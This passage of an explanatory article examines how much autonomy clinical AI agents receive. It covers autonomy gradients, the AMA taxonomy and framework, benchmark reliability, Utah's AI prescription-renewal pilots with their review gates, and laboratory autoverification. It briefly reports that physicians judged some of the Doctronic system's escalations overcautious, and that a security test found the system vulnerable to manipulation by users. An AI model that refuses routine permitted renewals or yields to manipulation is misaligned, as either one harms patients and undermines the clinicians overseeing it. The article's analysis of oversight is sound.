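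Other proposals draw a similar line. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical transition at L3 on a scale from L0 to L5, where the system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, distinguishes drafting an order set for approval from placing an order autonomously. It also recommends human oversight before consequential or irreversible actions, because a final review can become a formality. This agreement makes the boundary easier to use across specialties, but it isn't evidence that patients are safer on one side of it.

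One product already comes close to A3. UpDoc, which the Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a hospital physician, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. UpDoc instructs a patient, however, which is different from committing an order that a nurse or pharmacist will act on. (AI-issued prescriptions, which Utah has piloted, raise that second question directly.)

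A4 may follow soon. The Los Angeles Times article reports that the US government is soliciting proposals for AI that would independently manage heart failure. Some heart failure drugs lower potassium and others raise it, so the agent would make a series of linked decisions. A wrong dose on Monday would affect the blood test the agent used on Tuesday.

### Writing down the limits and defending them

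Liu and Liu want a hospital to record an agent's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice". The name comes from the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. For potassium, the hospital might allow one dose of up to 40 millimoles by mouth, followed by a repeat test. It might limit this to adults on general wards who have a potassium result between 3.0 and 3.4 from the past six hours and a recent normal kidney test. The agent would have to hand over anyone on dialysis or with another active potassium order. It would not be allowed to order intravenous potassium or change an existing order.

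*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a paper on kidney care, similarly calls for thresholds that determine which actions the software may execute automatically, which a clinician must confirm and which the software must escalate. Its examples of automatic tasks include monitoring laboratory values and spotting missing tests. An agent could therefore detect without approval that a potassium test had not been repeated, but a clinician would still have to confirm a dose.

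The second document is an "autonomy safety case". Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where an operator must use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Liu and Liu's version links the agent's authority to evidence from the place where the hospital will use the agent, and states the remaining risks. If the scope of practice requires a result from the past six hours, the safety case needs evidence that the agent reads the time of the blood draw, not the time the laboratory filed the result. A hospital whose laboratory software labels those times differently would need its own evidence.

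Some risk will remain even if the agent follows its rules perfectly. If a nurse takes blood from an arm with a saline drip running, the fluid can dilute the sample and make the potassium look low. The agent would then treat a deficiency that the patient doesn't have. The hospital might accept this risk because the agent can give only one limited dose by mouth before a repeat test. That argument wouldn't work for an agent allowed to give several doses in a row.

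The controls also cover what happens when a condition fails. Liu and Liu list three responses: withholding an action, downgrading it and suspending it. For example, the agent could withhold a potassium dose if the patient had no recent kidney test. After a model update, the hospital could downgrade the agent from A3 to A2, so that doctors released every order until new evidence was available. The hospital could also suspend the agent if the link to the laboratory failed.

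This scheme is still a proposal. Liu and Liu apply the gradient to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, but say this doesn't establish that delegated action is reliable or safe. They want independent evaluators to check whether different people assign the same level to the same system, and how much work the two documents create. The potassium protocol would be a good test, because some raters would probably treat Monday's order as authorisation. Liu and Liu also regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital can keep an agent at A1 or A2 indefinitely.

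### Acting to implement and acting to contest

American doctors bill for their services with a set of codes called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Its Appendix S, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous ones. Before a revision in 2026, it divided the autonomous services as follows:

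| Level | What the AI does | What a doctor or other qualified professional must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Draws conclusions and offers a diagnosis or treatment options | Act to implement them |
| II | Initiates a diagnosis or treatment options, with an alert or a chance to override | May have to act to implement them |
| III | Initiates treatment | Take the initiative to contest it |

If the doctor does nothing, the patient gets no potassium at Level I but gets the dose at Level III. Rungs 3 and 4 differ in the same way. It is easier to check whether an order takes effect when the doctor does nothing than to check how closely the doctor supervises.

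Level II is less clear. Because a doctor "may" have to act, it can cover both an order that waits for the doctor and one that goes ahead unless the doctor responds to an alert. The revision may help. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* announced sharper definitions across the three categories, with the core structure unchanged.

The taxonomy also uses "autonomous" differently from Liu and Liu's gradient. Appendix S bases autonomy on who draws the conclusion, while the gradient bases it on who executes the action. A system that reaches a diagnosis by itself can therefore be autonomous at Level I even if it cannot write to the chart, which would put it at A1 on the gradient. Both definitions are reasonable for their purposes, since an insurer wants to know who did the work it is paying for. But a billing category doesn't give software permission to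 write in a record, and a hospital shouldn't treat it as a safety rating.

### How the AMA wants authority to be earned

The AMA published a framework on 13 October 2026 that deals with permission more directly. It concerns AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Kallur, in a legal summary, sets out its four questions for healthcare providers:

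1. What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
2. What shows that it can perform this function, and what happens if it fails?
3. What may it do, under what conditions and with what oversight?
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The AMA recommends frequent review of the second and third answers. A hospital that began to admit sicker patients, for example, would therefore have to reconsider the potassium agent's authority even if nobody had changed the software. The evidence should be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are more serious, so an agent that orders intravenous potassium needs stronger evidence than one that orders a repeat blood test.

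The framework isn't binding, and its questions leave the hospital to decide how much evidence is enough, the same difficulty as with ExxonMobil's "acceptable" risk. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly criticizes governance frameworks for clinical AI in general for not clearly defining how oversight should change as autonomy grows, what level of review is still meaningful, or who is accountable when a patient is harmed. The AMA does address accountability, which it would assign according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who releases a pending order when the software shows a wrong kidney result would presumably bear less of the blame than the software company.

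The AMA will also seek laws that protect doctors from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. Its House of Delegates adopted this policy on 9 November 2026, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Without such protection, a doctor might find it safer to release a doubtful order than to reject it and explain why later, which would make the approval step less useful.

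The US government seems willing to move faster. On 13 November the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, released a non-binding roadmap for clinical AI. According to the National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, it favours starting with low-risk uses and a "competency-based" route to approval for medical devices, but also sets a "better than today" standard and emphasises monitoring after release. The National Law Review infers that the agency may support early adoption even where some risks remain. The AMA's principle, by contrast, requires evidence before an agent is given authority. Whether an agent is "better than today" depends largely on what it is compared with. It may do better than a ward where nobody replaces potassium on time but worse than one with an attentive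 pharmacist.

### A diagnostic agent and a summary writer

In 2026, *Nature* published one of the larger tests of a clinical agent. The agent, MIRA, worked on 574 emergency cases in a simulated patient record and correctly diagnosed 88.9 per cent of them. The *Hindustan Times* reports that in a comparison on 311 cases, MIRA was correct in 87.8 per cent and physicians in 78.1 per cent, a difference of about 30 cases.

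This is good evidence that an agent can gather information from a record and draw a conclusion from it. But the score measures diagnosis, and the low potassium in the example needs hardly any, because the laboratory has already reported it. The difficult part is choosing the dose and route, noticing the failing kidneys or the second order, and writing the result in the right chart. An agent could get every diagnosis right and still do these things badly. The record was also simulated, so no pharmacist or nurse acted on a mistaken entry.

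Better diagnosis doesn't necessarily lead to better treatment, either. The same article mentions a 2026 Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

A pilot at Stanford Health Care tested an agent with much less authority in real care. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes how the agent, MedAgentBrief, wrote a summary of each patient's hospital stay every night. It drafted the summary from the patient's history, physical examination and latest note, then went through the notes in chronological order, cross-checked the draft and added citations. The system emailed the summary to the physician, who could use it in the discharge papers or ignore it. The agent is on rung 2 because nothing reached the chart unless the physician put it there.

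Over ten weeks, the agent produced 1,274 summaries for 11 physicians on one inpatient unit. The summaries covered 384 discharges, and the physicians used them in about 219 (57 per cent). They left many unused, which suggests that they were choosing whether to use them, at least some of the time.

The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25 per cent, inaccuracies in 20 per cent and invented content in 2 per cent. They judged that 88 per cent had no potential for harm if left unedited. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later concluded that it posed no risk. These figures are reassuring for a draft that a physician will read, but less so for one that goes straight into the record, because the physicians saw some potential for harm in about one in eight.

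The omissions would also be harder to catch at a higher rung. Some summaries left out discharge plans for stable chronic conditions, and others failed to convey that the diagnosis was uncertain. The physicians could spot the gaps because they were treating the patients. Someone reviewing a sample of committed summaries a month later would have to read the whole chart to notice them. The study also covered only 100 summaries, and one serious error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent.

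The physicians' impressions were a poor guide to the time they saved. More than 65 per cent believed that the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Their average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, though exhaustion got worse for two of the ten who answered the survey. Less exhausted doctors are a good reason to keep such a tool, but a hospital deciding whether to give it more autonomy should measure errors itself rather than rely on staff impressions.

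### Right once and right every time

Benchmarks in which an agent must write to a test record come closer to what an order requires. One of them, MedAgentBench, includes potassium dosing. Testers can let the agent read the chart and write an order, then compare that order with the correct one. This catches mistakes that a written answer would not show, such as the right dose entered in the wrong unit.

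*Don't stop the heart* criticises MedAgentBench for testing potassium dosing with a single rule that leaves out much of the clinical complexity. Such a rule might give 10 millimoles for every 0.1 that the potassium result is below 3.5. A patient at 3.2 would get 30 millimoles, even with failing kidneys, which could make that dose dangerous. A patient at 2.5 would get 100, when the right response may be to call a doctor. An agent can get full marks for following the rule in all of these cases.

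A score can also mislead if the testers run each task only once. If an agent writes the correct order with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all *k* attempts is *p*^*k*. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 43 per cent chance (0.9^8) of succeeding on all of eight attempts.

| Success on one attempt | Success on all eight attempts |
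|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The agent would need to succeed 98.7 per cent of the time on each to have a 90 per cent chance of getting all eight right. Some evaluations instead count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. By that measure, the agent with a 90 per cent success rate looks almost perfect after eight attempts. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, where someone can pick out the attempt that worked, but a nurse may have given a wrong dose from the agent's first attempt before it makes a second.

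The same arithmetic applies within a single order. An agent may have to read the result, check kidney function, look for other orders, choose the dose and write the entry. If it does each of these five steps correctly 98 per cent of the time, it gets the whole order right about 90 per cent of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, and whether it holds affects how errors are distributed among patients. Two agents could both score 90 per cent on single attempts but fail in different ways. The first errs at random, with a one in ten chance of getting any order wrong. The second gets every order wrong for one patient in ten, perhaps because it misreads the charts of patients on dialysis, and makes no mistakes for the rest. Across eight different patients chosen at random, each agent has a 43 per cent chance of making no mistake. But if each patient needs eight doses, the first agent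 spreads its errors over most of the patients, while the second gives a tenth of them eight wrong doses in a row.

Running each benchmark task several times would tell the two agents apart. The hospital can have the first agent prepare each order three times and use the majority answer, which raises its success rate from 90 to about 97 per cent. The hospital can also escalate any order on which the attempts disagree. Neither measure helps with the second agent, because its attempts agree even when they are wrong. The hospital has to compare the second agent's orders with a pharmacist's to find the group of patients it fails on, then remove that group from the agent's scope of practice.

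## Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has written limits of this kind into contracts with several companies whose AI systems renew or issue prescriptions for real patients. The earliest contract is with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose system began renewing prescriptions around the start of 2026. A licensed physician had to approve every renewal for at least the first seven months, although Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that the system worked "without human oversight". The contract lets Utah remove the approval requirement in stages, which would take the system from rung 3 to rung 6.

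### An agreement not to enforce the law

Utah allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, and it has not changed that rule for AI. Instead, it agrees not to enforce the rule against a particular company for a limited time, in a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to negotiate these contracts. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign, which for prescriptions is the Division of Professional Licensing.

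The published contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", it carries signatures from 23 and 24 October 2025. In it the Division makes three promises:

- It will not act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, such as working without a licence, when the AI authorises a renewal.
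- It will not hold the AI to certain duties of a telehealth provider, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.
- It will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers.

The exemption from record-keeping is odd for a system that issues prescriptions. Doctronic commits to logging every decision the AI makes, but the patient's own doctor doesn't use those logs and may learn of a renewal only from pharmacy data.

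Once the state drops prior approval, a physician's name will appear on renewals that no physician has read. This obscures who wrote the record, as it does when an AI system writes under a doctor's login. Doctronic reduces the problem by telling pharmacists which renewals come from an AI. The office's FAQ says the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to discipline them.

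All other law stays in force, and patients can still sue. A state can't waive federal law, so Utah could not have let the AI sign for controlled drugs. The federal position on other drugs is less settled. In January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the Food and Drug Administration had declined to comment on the pilot and called it outside the agency's purview.

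### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

The signed agreement lists 192 drugs that Doctronic's system may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. They range from vitamins and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and heart drugs. The system may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and dispensing data. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks the patient about the condition, the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. It then authorises the renewal or escalates it. The patient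 can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal to one.

Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed but not what a doctor has since decided. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a drug may still look active in dispensing data after a doctor has stopped it. UW Health had the same problem before it sent cancellations electronically. When a stopped drug still looks active, Doctronic's system depends on the patient to say that the doctor stopped it, and a patient who misunderstood the doctor won't.

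### Which 250 cases a physician approves first

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | 3 |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case | 5 |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | 6 |

Press accounts disagree about how the 250 prescriptions are counted. In January, Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement signed three months earlier has a single count for the whole pilot. The state has since changed the rule, which makes the report roughly correct. According to the office's FAQ, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

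The change matters because, under the original count, 250 patients on blood pressure tablets could have been enough to move every drug on the list into phase two, including blood thinners. How much stricter the new rule is depends on how the drugs are grouped. If the groups are the list's nine drug classes, physicians must approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two. One class combines aspirin with four stronger anti-clotting drugs, including apixaban. If most of the 250 renewals in that class were for aspirin, they would provide little evidence of whether the system detects bleeding in patients on apixaban.

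Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement and the state's later letters require a review of every case. The agreement sets no deadline for that review, so a physician could find an error two weeks after the pharmacy has handed over a 90-day supply, and someone would then have to contact the patient.

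### Promotion by approval, demotion by discretion

The office must approve Doctronic's move to phase two, even after Doctronic reaches 250. The state also says that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, without setting a pass mark for any of it: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds speed and patient satisfaction. The office could therefore promote the system at 91 per cent physician agreement or hold it back at 97, and Doctronic could not cite a figure in the agreement to dispute either decision.

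No event or error rate triggers demotion either, though the state has the power to demote the system. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The office's director can also amend the safety protocol in writing, which presumably includes bringing back prior approval.

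Doctronic got into phase one on the evidence of a study of 500 urgent-care visits, whose authors include the company's two founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Urgent care is a different task from renewal because its patients usually have symptoms they can describe. A patient who wants more blood pressure tablets may feel fine despite having failing kidneys.

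### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and found 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate. For 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows:

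| The AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 thought the AI overcautious |

The system appears to separate easy requests from hard ones. Physicians favoured renewal in 742 of the 1,000 cases, if "overcautious" means that the physician would have renewed. A program that approved every request would therefore have agreed with them 74 per cent of the time, well below the system's 91 per cent.

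However, Doctronic's own physicians judged each renewal, and they relied on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease, the AI and the physician would probably both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The physicians' approvals are also weaker evidence if they had begun to trust the system and skim.

When a physician asked for more information, a second physician also reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement from 91 to 97 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare. This procedure can only raise the figure, because nobody reviewed the renewals that the first physician had approved, some of which a second physician might have rejected. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah says that reviewers agree with the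 AI as often as they agree with each other. To show this, Doctronic would need two physicians to independently review the same random sample of all cases.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the 91 per cent figure depends on that number. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 84 to 95 per cent, compared with 89 to 93 per cent for 1,000 renewals.

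About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to manipulate it, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

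Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, given that its physicians thought many of the escalations were overcautious. The state says it is in no rush for that, and with good reason, because a system tuned to escalate less would approve some requests that now go to a physician. The first five months provide no evidence of how well it would choose them. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

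After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, and the office had started an independent review of Doctronic's data. In October 2026 Utah announced outside evaluators and a group of new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The office's FAQ describes what such evaluators do but gives no findings on Doctronic. According to the FAQ, the agreement's 12 months end in October 2026, and any extension requires a decision by the office.

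### Stricter gates for Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements set pass marks, which its agreement with Doctronic does not. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania, is pregnant, or asks for a person. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the system to agree with physicians on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

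Nolla Health's system diagnoses mild to moderate acne and writes the first prescription, rather than only renewing an existing one. It may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. A "hard stop" blocks the prescription or passes the patient to a physician if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The fee starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

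| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| May write | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | New prescriptions for acne |
| Approved beforehand | 250 per group of drugs | 250 requests | 100 prescriptions, each by two physicians |
| All reviewed afterwards | The next 1,000 patients | The next 1,000 requests | The next 400 prescriptions, weekly |
| Sample after that | 5–10% a month | Monthly, at random | At least 10% a month |
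| Pass mark | None stated | Over 98%, then over 99% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop |

Doctronic's 91 per cent would fail both of the other companies' gates. Its 97 per cent, which includes the second physician's opinion, would pass Nolla's gate but not Legion's. A pass mark is therefore of limited use unless the pilot's terms also define agreement by specifying who reviews, what they see, and whether a request for more information counts against the system.

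Nolla's gate is also easier to pass than it looks. If the true agreement rate were only 92 per cent, the system would still have about an 18 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement on 100 prescriptions. The strictness of the requirement to miss no hard stops depends on how many patients should trigger one. If five of the first 100 should, and the system catches all five, it could still miss 45 per cent of such patients in the long run. Perhaps for this reason, the office refers in its FAQ to evidence from "hundreds of cases" before weekly review begins, though a first stage of 100 can't supply that many.

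Nolla's terms are the clearest on demotion. The company must report a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. This works for harms that patients or physicians notice, but a cream that does nothing would not trigger the review.

August AI, which Utah approved at the same time as Nolla, renews prescriptions for maintenance drugs for stable adults. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes checks like Doctronic's, with a screen for suicidality. Prescribers at first approve renewals before release, then move to reviewing them afterwards in later phases. The third new company, Expect Fitness, uses AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders. Its system also assigns diagnosis codes, so it too may affect a patient's record.

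### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that physicians find no errors at all in the first 250 renewals. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct renewals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a run is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

For 250 renewals this comes to 1.2 per cent.

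| Cases without an error | True error rate could still be | Where a pilot reaches this number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | End of Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | End of Legion's first stage, or of Doctronic's first phase for one group of drugs |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of Nolla's weekly reviews |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of Legion's full reviews |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | None of these pilots before sampling begins |

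An error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 120 wrong renewals in 10,000, which might be tolerable for vitamins but not for apixaban. Doctronic's nine classes together might come close to the 3,000 renewals needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, but 250 renewals of eye drops don't show how often the system makes errors with antidepressants.

These are also best cases, since Legion may pass its first gate with up to four disagreements in 250. If all four were real errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers spot every error, but they can't spot one that depends on something the patient never mentioned.

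Once sampling begins, most errors will go unseen. Suppose that a month's 1,000 prescriptions contain 5 errors and physicians check a random 10 per cent. Each error has a 90 per cent chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of missing all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If Doctronic samples only 5 per cent, as its agreement allows, that chance rises to about 77 per cent.

Reviewers would eventually find a steady fault. With 5 errors every month, six monthly checks of 10 per cent of prescriptions have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. By then 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription, and physicians would have reviewed about three of those prescriptions. The office could improve on this without giving reviewers more work if it sampled unevenly, for example by checking every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals.

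### The medical board demands a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the office suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The signatories complained that they had heard of the agreement only once the system was live, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such a programme first. They argued that a renewal requires a practitioner to reassess the patient, because someone who keeps refilling a drug without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

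The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the pilot included many of their suggestions. The state considered the pilot to be already operating at the standard of care because a physician still approved every renewal. It denied any financial interest and pointed out that the board's role is only advisory. It also criticised the board members for agreeing on their demand outside a public meeting.

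The state was right that suspending the pilot in April would have removed little immediate danger, provided that the physicians were reading the cases. But the board objected to AI renewal itself, and the agreement is meant to phase out the physician approval that the state cited in its defence, so that defence would be weaker once Doctronic enters phase two.

The board got some of what it wanted. The office and the board set up a joint working group, which now comments on new proposals before the state approves them. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had also criticised particular drugs on Doctronic's list. The office responded in its memorandum of 6 May by proposing to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and Doctronic's list no longer includes it. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before every refill and escalate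 if the patient reports any. It also proposed that a physician see these patients after about 90 days and twice a year after that.

### Whether a renewal is a clinical decision

In its proposal, Doctronic calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks" and says clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) told the office that renewal "is not an administrative exercise", because the patient's condition may have changed or a blood test may be overdue. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a refill, in which case someone has to work out whether the drug caused it.

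The state's best argument is that renewals often get little scrutiny even without AI. Its memorandum notes that covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Pharmacists in most states may supply an emergency refill from dispensing history alone, and in Utah they can do so for 30 days. Refusing a renewal can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. The office concedes, however, that it doesn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot has benefits.

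The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks. A pharmacist can see the patient and may know them. An emergency refill also covers only a short gap, whereas Doctronic's system renews drugs for chronic conditions, for which doctors judge whether the dose is still right mainly from trends in blood tests and blood pressure.

Doctronic's own results support the board on this point. Out of 1,000 requests, its physicians thought 193 were correctly sent to a person and wanted more information about another 65. In their judgement, then, about a quarter of the requests were not routine, or about a fifth going by the second physician's opinion. Most renewals may well be simple, but finding the ones that aren't takes clinical judgement, whoever does it.

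The state has in effect accepted this. Doctronic would hardly need a promise that the Division won't pursue it for unlicensed practice if renewal were clearly just paperwork. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its memorandum, the office asked Doctronic to drop the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals, because the AI was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have mostly not had to decide such claims, so how they would treat one is still unknown.

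John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, had a different worry, that renewals would start a "slippery slope". Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), an article favourable to the pilot, quotes his remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* in June. Four months later, before Doctronic had left phase one, Utah let Nolla's system diagnose patients and start treatment. The state did move quickly, but it chose a mild condition and skin treatments, and set a stricter gate.

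If renewal is a clinical decision, the AI needs clinical information. The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record but decided against it because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would shut many of them out. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic recommend sharing the record or having a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines. The office argued that a strict rule would add little safety, partly because Doctronic's list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it asks for current laboratory values before the system renews apixaban, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The office's other reason was that a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out, but this will no longer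 be true in phase two.

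## Laboratory results and X-ray reports released without a human reader

For about twenty years, medical laboratories have been sending test results to patients' charts without the prior approval that each Doctronic renewal needs in phase one. They call this practice autoverification. An analyser measures a blood sample, and a program checks the result against rules that the laboratory's medical staff have set. A result that passes goes straight into the record. An early guide to the method was CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006). (CLSI, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, is an American non-profit body that writes guidelines for laboratories.)

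Traditional autoverification programs apply fixed rules and don't use AI. The system that Zhongshan Hospital in China set up in 2012 had 359 rules for 60 tests and released only reports that broke none of them, according to *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*.

The New York State Department of Health (2021) defines checking results (autoverification) separately from releasing them (autorelease). A laboratory that lets software check its results but has a person release them is on rung 3. If the software also releases them, the laboratory is on rung 7, or on rung 6 if staff review a sample afterwards.

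ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, normally requires authorised staff to review results before release. Software may do this instead if the laboratory has approved the criteria beforehand and the staff responsible for releasing results understand them. *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023), from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, summarises these requirements.

### The route of one potassium result

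The potassium result of 3.2 millimoles per litre in the earlier example had to enter the chart before a doctor or an AI agent could act on it. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, advise Croatian laboratories on which checks to apply. For potassium they might run as follows, with illustrative limits:

1. The software checks that the patient's age and sex are on file, since normal values can depend on them.
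2. It reads the analyser's messages. A warning about a clot or an expired reagent stops the result, but the flag "L", for a value below the reference interval, does not.
3. It checks that the analyser has passed its latest quality control.
4. It looks up how many red cells have burst in the sample (haemolysis).
5. It compares 3.2 with the critical limits, beyond which a patient needs urgent attention. If the result were below 2.8, the software would hold it and a person would alert the doctor.
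6. It compares 3.2 with the range that the laboratory allows for automatic release.
7. It compares 3.2 with the patient's previous result, which is called a delta check.

The fourth check is especially important for potassium. Red blood cells contain a lot of it, so when they burst (haemolysis), a dangerously low level can look only slightly low. Marquardt, Stang and colleagues (2019), in *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, suggest that the software add a comment on how severe the haemolysis is. If the haemolysis is gross, the laboratory may have the software replace the potassium result with "test not performed".

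In the sixth check, two careful laboratories can treat the same result differently, depending on the range they choose. The software holds a result of 3.2 if the range is the reference interval, which starts at 3.5, but releases it if the range extends to the critical limits. Rimac and colleagues also mention ranges based on past results, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile.

For the delta check, a laboratory can calculate how far two results may differ through ordinary variation alone:

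reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

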